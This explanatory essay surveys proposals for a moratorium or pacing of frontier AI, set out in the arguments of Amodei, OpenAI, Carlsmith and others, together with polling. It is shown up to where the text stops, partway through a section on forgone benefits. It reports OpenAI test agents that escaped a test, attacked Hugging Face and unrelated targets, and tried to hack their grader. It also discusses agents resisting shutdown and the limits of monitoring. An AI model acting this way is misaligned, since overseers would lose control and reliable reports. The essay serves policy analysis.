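# A moratorium on frontier AI development: the arguments for and against, and whether refusing to engage is a policy choice

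## What a moratorium on frontier AI would be, and who is asking for what

A moratorium on frontier AI development would forbid anyone to build AI systems above a stated level of capability, for a fixed time or until a stated condition is met. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the training runs meant to surpass them. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Since then, two members of the US Congress have drafted a bill that includes a moratorium, and the heads of the largest AI companies have begun asking governments to slow them down, though not to halt them.

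"Pause" and "pacing" do not mean the same thing as "moratorium". A pause is any temporary stop, voluntary or imposed, by one developer or by many, so a company that suspends its own training has paused without any moratorium. Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities advance while development continues. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a September statement, "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'" (reported in the Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, the maker of Claude, also describes pacing as continuing to train models, but with adequate time for companies to align them (make them reliably pursue what developers and users intend) and outside evaluators to confirm the work.

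### What there is to stop

To create a model in a training run, engineers start with a network of many billions of adjustable numbers, feed it text and other data, and repeatedly adjust the numbers so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes this as training a predictor on a very large corpus of data. This first stage, pretraining, is the longest and most expensive, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). In post-training, developers then train the model further to follow instructions, use tools and reason at length.

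Release is a separate step, in which the company gives outsiders access to the model. Between training and release, staff can use the finished model inside the company, including to design its successor. A rule that covered only releases would not restrict this. For this reason, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count longer safety testing before release as pacing, since capabilities inside the laboratories would grow as fast as before.

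Training a frontier model takes so much arithmetic that a single chip would need centuries to do it. Developers therefore divide the work among many thousands of specialised chips, which need very fast links because they constantly exchange results. This computing power is called compute, and it is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. According to ChinaTalk, each further step in capability of the same size requires a developer to multiply the compute, and so the cluster, rather than add a fixed amount. Clusters large enough for frontier training are expensive and use a lot of power, and most plans for enforcing a stop start from them.

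But pretraining compute is only one source of AI progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that on OpenAI's own figures GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining. Nearly all of the company's gains in that period came from post-training and from models that reason before they answer. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of measurement. If the figures are roughly right, a rule adopted in 2023 that covered only pretraining would have left most of those gains legal.

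Proposals differ on what would stop, whom the rule would bind, how long it would last, what would trigger it and what would end it. The trigger and the ending deserve more attention than they usually get. A moratorium that starts on signature needs no test of danger, whereas one that starts at a capability threshold needs somebody to measure capability and somebody to believe the measurement. A moratorium with a fixed end date would expire even if nobody had solved the problems that prompted it, while one that lasts until a condition such as proof of safety is met might never end.

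### Calls for a stop

The signatories of the 2023 letter asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Amodei now writes that the idea made little sense at the time because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. He says the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two would be well worth having today.

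In October 2025 the same institute gathered signatures for a different demand, a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The prohibition would stay until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably and strong public support. It applied to a kind of system that nobody had built rather than to the next model, so a developer could accept the statement and continue training for some time.

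Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill combining both ideas on 23 September 2026. Its one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency is running and has rules and a review process in place. Individuals who break the rules would face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution. Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

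The bill's definitions matter more than its penalties. Press accounts describe the forbidden systems as superior to humans, with ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, for instance, citing "cognitive capabilities superior to humans in most domains". The sponsors' own summary also includes any system that *matches* human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Under that wording, a prosecutor could argue that some existing models already qualify. The summary gives no threshold for "advanced" AI, the category the pause would cover.

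Also in September, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for a moratorium on frontier AI that would be global from the start, according to the headline of the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Sanders and Casar would instead legislate for the United States first and then seek agreements abroad.

### Calls for a slower pace

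In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately controlling the speed of automated AI research. It does not ask anyone to use those tools yet, so it is not a call for a moratorium. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories believe companies are close to automating their own research, that capabilities may then advance faster than people can understand and control them, and that no company or country can realistically slow down alone.

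The signatories include senior figures at the leading laboratories. Amodei signed with four of Anthropic's other co-founders, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah. So did Pachocki and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, of OpenAI, Shengjia Zhao of Meta, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Their agreement is limited, however. In personal comments on the statement's website, reviewed by The Decoder, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI was unsure what form the tools should take and worried that they might sprawl. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would prefer that the laboratories design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in, even though the statement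 he signed is a petition to the government.

Amodei's essay of 12 September proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where antitrust or other law stands in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for other companies. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday.

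Agreeing on what that meant took longer. In October Altman explained three proposals then in circulation to OpenAI's employees. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would soon learn how hard pacing is to do, let alone to agree on with competitors.

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for federal legislation. The fullest account of them is by Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

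1. Risk assessment. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government could block releases, and also internal training and use, through a defined administrative process.
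3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would have to grant the access that Anthropic has granted voluntarily.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI with less and less human work. A markedly more capable model could not help to improve future frontier models during a waiting period. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, a Turkish report, quotes the terms: perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, with a competent agency free to extend the wait substantially.
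5. Pacing the frontier. The law would moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The fifth principle is the vaguest, and reporters have interpreted it differently. Stanton presents it as a limit on the rate of advance. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before going further. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* describes a block on development once a model passes certain thresholds. The last two readings are much closer to a moratorium than the first.

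Amodei would make the federal rules a minimum. In the passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and he does not want compliance to shield a company from liability for harm. He would hold China back mainly through export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman answered within hours with an essay on OpenAI's website. They propose limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, which could loosen as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, they would focus on monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing.

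Their threshold would be measured in perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage of N tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible option before seeing which one comes next. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would score 10, the same as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options each time. Better predictors score lower, so a cap on intelligence would be a minimum allowed perplexity. Mowshowitz welcomes the publication of OpenAI's figures but sees two obvious problems: the score covers only pretraining, which is at best half of what makes a model capable, and scores from different companies are hard to compare because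 companies split text differently and train on different data.

On the five points, the proposals line up as follows.

| Proposal | What stops | Who is bound | How long | Trigger | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All laboratories | At least six months | None: starts at once | The passage of time |
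| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Everyone | Open-ended | None: starts at once | Scientific consensus on safety, plus public support |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet | Nobody yet; the US government is the addressee | Open | Open | Open |
| Civil society call, September 2026 | Frontier AI | The whole world | Outcome of negotiation | Outcome of negotiation | Outcome of negotiation |
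| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | Superintelligence; "advanced" development | Any person or entity | Permanent; temporary | Passage of the bill | Nothing; working agency with rules |
| Amodei, 12 September 2026 | Nothing; progress slows | Companies in democracies, then other states | Open-ended | None: starts at once | Open |
| Amodei, 30 November 2026 | Use of a new model to build the next; whatever the government blocks | Frontier companies under US law | 60 to 90 days, extendable | A markedly stronger model; unacceptable risk | Expiry of the wait; agency decision |
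| OpenAI, 30 November 2026 | Progress past a threshold | Every frontier laboratory | Open-ended | Arrival at the threshold | Demonstration of safeguards |

Campaigners would mostly stop first and ask for proof afterwards. The later company proposals let work continue until a model reaches some mark.

### Hard cases

Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). This is a unilateral pause rather than a moratorium, because no rule requires it, nobody else has to observe it, and Anthropic can end it on its own. It is also a narrow pause, covering only one stage of one model. UA.News notes that smaller-scale research continues inside the company and will make up part of the lost time. In the same month, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to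 a Bulgarian report, *Страх от загуба на контрол*. The January date is also conditional, since Amodei says he will extend the delay if security is not good enough by then.

The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require is harder to classify. It would bind every frontier company for a fixed time, but it would forbid only one use of a finished model, not the development of models above some level. During the wait, a company could sell the new model, and its researchers could continue designing the successor with the help of older ones. That makes the wait a form of pacing rather than a moratorium. However, the more of the research the newest model does, the closer the wait comes to a real stop, and an agency with power to extend it could turn it into one. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told TechCrunch, in remarks that Common Dreams reprints, that the waiting periods are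 too short and that nothing in Amodei's plan would keep progress from accelerating dramatically. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days.

OpenAI's proposed thresholds fit the definition of a conditional moratorium given above, although Altman and Brockman do not use the word. Once somebody reached a stated capability, a binding rule would forbid further progress until developers had shown sufficient safeguards. The label would matter little if that were easy to show. But Altman and Brockman write that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, and they propose monitorability as the test for the first threshold. Allen (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, summarises interviews by his Axios colleague Madison Mills with more than two dozen sources, who told her that researchers have no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models. If the sources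 are right, the first threshold might block progress for a long time.

So on paper, the companies and the campaigners are closer than their speeches suggest. Much of their disagreement is about whether to stop at today's models or at some later point, and what would count as proof of safety. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, doubt that such proof is available at all. Common Dreams quotes their warning that regulators cannot reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, so case-by-case approval could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

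### Two other moratoria

In Washington in 2025, "AI moratorium" usually meant a pause on state AI regulation rather than on AI development. House Republicans proposed a clause barring states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but the Senate struck it out. Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium because, he says in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, it offered no federal legislation to replace the state laws.

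A data-centre moratorium halts the construction of new data centres. A town or county typically imposes one because its residents object to the demand for power, water or land. It affects frontier AI only indirectly, because existing clusters keep running, developers can build elsewhere, and the halt applies equally to data centres that do ordinary cloud computing.

### The position in early December 2026

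On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, leaders of the top laboratories spoke out within hours of one another. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report of 2 December, names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, in addition to Amodei, Altman and Brockman. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Suleyman said there was no path forward without regulation.

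None of them asked for a halt. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first and that the benefits are large, and he believes that safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be developed safely. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had already rejected permanently stopping the development of AI generally smarter than humans in 2023, as neither possible nor desirable. Some of the companies' employees disagree, and Mills found insiders who want the training of new models to end entirely.

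Others distrust the request for limits. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules with fixed costs that large laboratories can afford but small firms can't. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, likes much of the essay but notes that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden certain state AI laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. New frontier models also keep appearing. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest.

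American companies have so far bound themselves only through a voluntary accord, signed at the White House on 29 September. The Los Angeles Times thought the Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers in the midterm elections and take over in January, and their Senate leadership promises comprehensive AI legislation. President Trump can still veto bills, and Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto anything Congress passes. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Axios reported no new laws and no real enforcement.

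## The case for stopping, premise by premise

People who want frontier development halted, and not merely slowed, give many reasons, but most versions of their argument need five premises:

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe that nobody could undo.
2. Making AI safe takes calendar time, and the present pace does not leave enough of it.
3. Nobody can predict dangerous capabilities well enough to stop just before they appear.
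4. Researchers and governments would make good use of the time gained.
5. Milder measures, such as testing and licensing, would not be enough.

If all five premises hold, the case for a halt is strong unless its drawbacks outweigh the danger it averts. But the premises are not equally strong, and many people accept only some of them. Amodei accepts something close to the first two and still opposes a halt. A separate argument, that the public never agreed to bear the risk, needs fewer premises.

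### Premise 1: a catastrophe that nobody could undo

The first premise is that an AI catastrophe might leave nobody able to find the fault and fix other systems, as investigators and engineers do after a plane crash. Campaigners worry most about loss of control, a scenario in which AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend and people can no longer correct them or switch them off.

This could happen without anyone building a malicious machine. Developers train AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps) partly by rewarding good results, so an agent may learn any method that earns a good score, including methods nobody wanted. Computing power, access to other systems and continued operation are useful for almost any aim, so a capable agent with the wrong aim would tend to acquire more computing power and access, and to resist shutdown. Because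 an agent is software, it could also copy itself to many machines, which would make it hard to remove.

British officials take the possibility seriously. A December 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute gives the worst case as "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". Lord Hunt, a Labour peer and former minister, quotes it in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (February 2026). He adds that the latest International AI Safety Report describes scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

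These documents describe a catastrophe as possible but don't estimate how likely it is. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. A colleague of his had just resigned over the same fear. Hubinger's figure is a degree of belief, since there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. His warning carries some weight because he knows the models well and his employer makes money by building them. But people who already fear AI are more likely than others to work on its safety, so opinions from inside the laboratories are not a neutral sample.

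The evidence is firmer that developers can lose control of agents on a small scale. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The Straits Times reports that the agents escaped a controlled test and that neither company knew at first. Amodei describes them as a fanatically devoted collective. Without being asked, they attacked targets unrelated to their task. They also sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance.

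Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he worries about the same behaviour in more capable agents. He thinks that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

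The incident supports part of the premise, since it is evidence that agents can acquire aims their developers did not give them and act on those aims outside the laboratory. It does not show that the result could be irreversible. People could recover even from the botnet disaster that Amodei fears, and the claim that AI could go further and cause extinction still rests on argument.

Optimists about alignment have a serious objection to that argument. Developers can read and alter every number in a neural network, whereas parents and teachers cannot see inside a child's brain. Training adjusts those numbers directly, so it should weaken any secret plan that does nothing to improve performance. But if tampering with the grader raises an agent's score, training will strengthen that habit. Developers can also read the numbers without understanding them. In July, OpenAI had full access to the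 insides of its own agents and still did not know at first what they were doing.

### Premise 2: safety takes time that the present pace does not allow

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the fullest recent treatment of this premise in his March 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He works at Anthropic, but the views in the essay are his own. He says safe development depends on three things: progress in making systems safe, the ability to evaluate how risky they are, and capability restraint, which means holding development back when the other two have not kept up.

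Carlsmith's basic argument is that at each stage, developers need enough time to make sure the systems they build in the next stage will not destroy humanity. If they do not have enough time and do not slow down, they fail. Some opponents of restraint admit that this could realistically happen, and Carlsmith says their position on those scenarios amounts to "our plan is to die". He has less to say to people who consider the whole danger silly, but he asks what would change their minds about it and what they would then think of restraint.

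The companies hope that AI itself will do much of the safety research. So does Carlsmith, because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow. But he insists that it still matters how much time the AI researchers have, and some simple algebra shows why. Suppose that making the next generation safe takes W researcher-months of work, that N researchers share the work, and that the next generation will be ready in T months. Suppose also that part of the job takes a fixed time F however many researchers there are, because people have to check the results or wait for slow experiments. The safety work is finished in time only if

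W/N + F ≤ T.

Now let AI do research too. It speeds up the safety work by a factor a, but it also speeds up work on capabilities, so the next generation arrives sooner by a factor b. The condition becomes

W/(aN) + F ≤ T/b.

In an invented example, the safety work requires 1,100 researcher-months, shared among 100 researchers, plus half a month of checking, and the next generation of models arrives in 12 months. Without automation, the safety work takes 11.5 months and finishes half a month early. If AI makes both safety and capabilities research ten times faster but doesn't shorten the checking, the safety work takes 1.6 months and the next generation arrives after 1.2, so the safety work finishes 0.4 months late.

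So automation might cut the time that safety work needs from years to months, but it also makes those months harder to get, because they fall when capabilities are advancing fastest. Restraint helps by keeping *b* down, which is the purpose of Amodei's proposed waiting period for new models. A company could also try to raise *a* by giving more of its AI labour to safety, which would require no halt. But nobody can rely on the automated researchers' results until those researchers are trustworthy. Carlsmith considers making them trustworthy an especially important goal for technical work today.

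One premise of the case for stopping is that the present pace is too fast. Amodei says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is getting better at building the next generation of AI. He warns that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. Politics moves even more slowly, so legislators would not be ready even if laboratories solved the technical problem. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points out that in four years models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.

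Not everyone accepts that safety research has to meet a deadline. Critics of the 2023 pause letter argued that AI improves in fairly small steps, so developers can use one well-tested generation to help align the next. On this view, each new model brings better tools for safety work as well as new dangers. That is plausible as long as the older model is reliable and somebody has taken the time to check. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not reliable. And if AI research keeps accelerating, the steps between generations will get bigger or more frequent, leaving less time to check each one.

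### Premise 3: nobody can tell when to stop

One compromise is to continue developing frontier AI until danger is close and then stop. This would preserve most of the benefits of AI, but it requires an accurate forecast of the danger.

Developers can forecast some measures well, such as perplexity, an average over a model's predictions that improves smoothly as compute grows. People who doubt that danger will appear suddenly also argue that some apparent leaps in ability came from how researchers scored the tests, and that finer scoring shows gradual improvement. They are probably right about averages, and if danger also grew gradually, regulators would be able to anticipate it.

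But a smooth average cannot be used to predict when a model will learn a particular skill, such as escaping a test environment. Behaviour is even harder to predict. An evaluator who had correctly predicted how well OpenAI's agents could hack would not have known from this that they would attack a company nobody had mentioned.

Carlsmith also warns against treating capability as a single scale that ends in superintelligence. How dangerous a system is depends on how intelligent it is, how general it is, how independently it acts and how long-term its goals are. If so, there may be no single threshold that developers could stop just short of.

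A plan to stop as soon as testing reveals a danger also depends on the tests themselves being safe to run, and in the July incident the agents escaped from a test.

But if nobody can predict which model will be dangerous, campaigners cannot show that the next one will be, and Amodei's forecast of a botnet within six to twelve months deserves the same doubt as anyone else's. Campaigners fall back on the first premise. They argue that the world can start again if it stops too early, but the damage may be permanent if it stops too late. This is a reasonable way to think about irreversible harm, but taken alone it would also have justified a halt in 2023, when models could barely act in the world, and it provides no basis for deciding when to resume.

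Carlsmith recommends "building the brakes", or creating the ability to slow or stop now and using it if stronger evidence of danger appears. This requires less foresight than timing a stop perfectly, but governments would still have to notice the evidence, agree on what it meant and act before the next generation of models arrived. Amodei's comparison with Treebeard gives little reason for confidence that they could.

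### Premise 4: what the extra time would be for

Critics of the 2023 letter disputed this premise. Alignment researchers learn by testing ideas on real models, seeing what fails and trying again. The critics argued that a pause would break this cycle by leaving researchers with nothing stronger than GPT-4, which developers could already align fairly well.

The critics expected a pause to bring back the conditions of the years before 2020, when researchers had no AI that was even remotely general and so worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy problems. By the critics' account, little of that work proved useful for the language models that followed. The techniques that did help came from working with the models. One was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind the raters prefer. The critics thought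 that during a pause, wrong theories would become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them.

Amodei agrees with the critics about 2023 but thinks the situation has since changed. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. They can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these behaviours directly instead of speculating. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two for this work.

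The two positions are compatible. Both assume that safety research is only as good as the models available to study, and Amodei adds that the models have become good enough. But a moratorium would freeze the supply of new models. Researchers would eventually learn most of what they could from the existing ones, and the next generation might fail in ways that no existing model does. Amodei's position avoids this problem because new models would keep arriving under pacing. His claim that the models are good enough supports a stop of a year or two far better than one that lasts until scientists reach a consensus.

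Carlsmith comes to a similar view by asking what the time gained from a delay should be used for. His answer is alignment research, done increasingly by AI. He expects the first few years to be the most valuable, because researchers would begin with the easiest improvements. But automated research needs capable models and plenty of compute to run them, so a moratorium that simply closed the large clusters would shut down much of the work it was meant to make time for.

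Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book argues for an international ban, would use the time differently. They doubt that today's researchers are intelligent enough to solve alignment. According to Carlsmith, their plan is to enhance human intelligence first and let the enhanced people work on the problem. Carlsmith thinks any biological route would probably take more than a decade, since scientists would have to develop the methods, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the research. Enhanced people might also seek power for themselves.

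Whole brain emulation, which would reproduce the working structure of a human brain in software, could eventually be faster because emulated researchers could be copied and run at high speed. Carlsmith thinks the technology is still a long way off and cites a 2025 estimate by Zanichelli and colleagues that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. AI could speed up its development, but he expects trustworthy automated researchers to arrive sooner.

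How long a halt must last therefore depends on what it is for. A pause to study current models needs a year or two, while one meant to wait for cleverer humans must survive many changes of government. Either way, someone also has to make sure the safety work gets done, because a ban on training does not oblige any company to do it. Carlsmith disagrees with some campaigners who say the safety community should give up technical alignment work and concentrate on winning a ban. He sees many realistic futures, with and without a pause, in which the technical work makes a difference.

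### Premise 5: why milder measures might not be enough

Voluntary restraint is the mildest measure and requires no treaty or law. A developer that is ahead can "burn" its lead, in Carlsmith's phrase, by using the time for safety work. It can also drop out of the race and publish safety research for everyone to use. But a four-month lead gives a developer at most four months, and one that drops out leaves the dangerous work to those who continue. Hunt notes that Demis Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same, but Hunt saw no sign that the companies could or would manage this by themselves.

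Compulsory testing and licensing is a much stronger alternative. Under the domestic scheme that Carlsmith favours, a company would have to submit a safety case, a detailed argument with evidence that its next step is safe. The company could not legally go ahead until a neutral third party had certified that it met clear standards. He wants safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, which he says is vastly more than AI companies have to provide now.

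A person can accept the first four premises and still prefer a licensing system to a moratorium. Carlsmith doubts that anyone could keep a worldwide ban going for decades, given how many actors might be able to build dangerous AI, how often governments change and how hard it is to police research on algorithms. If a ban is going to end anyway, the rules that apply afterwards matter most. The old race would resume after a single pause, whereas a licensing system would apply again to each new generation of models. Licensing would also let safety researchers keep working with capable systems and let the public use harmless applications, which might make governments more willing to adopt it.

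The regulator would not need to own any AI either. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them. That separation is familiar in domestic law, though it would be harder to achieve between rival states, which have no neutral authority.

Campaigners can reply, as Westover and Sheffield do, that licensing depends on knowledge that, according to the third premise, we lack. An honest examiner who could not judge a safety case would have to refuse it. If no company could write a convincing one, the licensing law would amount to a moratorium. But an examiner under commercial or political pressure might approve the application anyway.

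When the evidence is unclear, much depends on who has the burden of proof. Development stops by default if the developer must prove that a model is safe, but continues if an agency must prove that it is dangerous. OpenAI's proposed thresholds put the burden on the developer, while Amodei's November principles seem to put it on the government. Two laws that both require "testing and licensing" could differ from each other on this point more than either differs from a moratorium.

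Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes a narrower ban, on systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability. Developers would concentrate instead on "tool AI", which he hopes would do much of what people want from AI. Carlsmith likes the idea of steering development as well as stopping it, but suspects that people would have to give up more than such proposals suggest. He also accepts that a crude worldwide stop, with no plan for ending it, might be worth having if further progress were dangerous enough and anything subtler were too complicated to set up.

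This is the least secure of the five premises. The case against voluntary restraint is good, but the case against licensing is strong only if regulators cannot evaluate the next generation of models, and they could become able to as evaluation improves.

### The argument from consent

The argument from consent is that developers are exposing everyone to a danger that some of them describe as possible extinction, and most of the people exposed have had no say. Similarly, a firm that wants to store explosives next to a town needs a permit even if an explosion is unlikely, because the neighbours would bear the risk while the firm kept the profit. The argument does not require the danger to be probable, and it does not depend on what researchers would do with extra time. It explains why the superintelligence statement of October 2025, which Hunt supports, makes public support a condition of going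 ahead.

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026 about the speed of AI development in the United States. Of those polled, 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points, and 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too fast" (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

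In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing, 13% said it would be a bad thing, and the rest were unsure or did not answer, according to the Straits Times. Asked which was more important for the United States, 73% chose developing AI safely and responsibly, and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. The margin of error was 3 points, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll*.

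The public seems to distinguish between slowing AI development and stopping it. *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News report on another September poll, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. But its headline finding was that they want to slow development rather than stop it. On this evidence, the public is closer to Amodei's position than to that of the campaigners who speak on its behalf.

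More Americans see a high risk of hacking and job losses from AI than of extinction. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos about the risks that might come with the growth of AI. It found that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, compared with 73% for the hacking of secure computer systems and 65% for the loss of many jobs. A third is a large share for such a belief, but many of those who want AI to slow down must have other reasons. A moratorium designed to prevent loss of control might do little for a truck driver who worries about self-driving trucks.

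The September surveys also came at an unusual time, after the Hugging Face incident and the companies' own calls for a slowdown. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about those calls. Opinion may shift as the news changes. Americans also cannot consent on behalf of people in other countries, who would share the risk.

A more basic objection is that a halt also affects people who have not agreed to it, including patients who might have benefited from faster medical research. Campaigners can answer that people could still choose to develop AI after a delay, but not after extinction. This reply is fair for a short delay, but weaker for people who would die before a long moratorium ended.

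The argument from consent therefore shows who should decide more clearly than what they should decide. It is a reason not to leave the decision to a few companies, but a legislature that debated the risk and voted to go ahead would satisfy it as well as one that voted to stop. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But Labow reports that 39% trust neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusts either party more than the other.

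## What a delay would cost, and how large a fall in risk would repay it

A moratorium would delay the benefits of more capable AI. About 170,000 people die every day, a figure that the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets against the dangers of AI in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). If a future system would help to prevent many of those deaths, then each year of delay would include deaths it could have prevented. Anyone who wants a halt should therefore be able to say how much a year of delay must reduce the risk from AI to justify those deaths. The calculation is fairly easy, and most of the disagreement is about which numbers to use in it.

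### The argument from forgone benefits

An early version of the argument that a pause would delay AI's benefits appeared in 2023, a week after the Future of Life Institute published its open letter. In the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole described what they had heard at the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, about using AI to detect strokes, heart attacks and cancers early and to treat Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. They also expected AI to make clean electricity cheaper by making fission reactors more efficient and helping to control fusion reactors.

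Their article is now mainly of historical interest. It described the letter as a freeze on AI research and deployment in general, but the letter covered only the training of models beyond GPT-4. A hospital could have kept using a small specialised model to read scans. The three writers also conceded that many of the advances they hoped for would take years to reach the public anyway.

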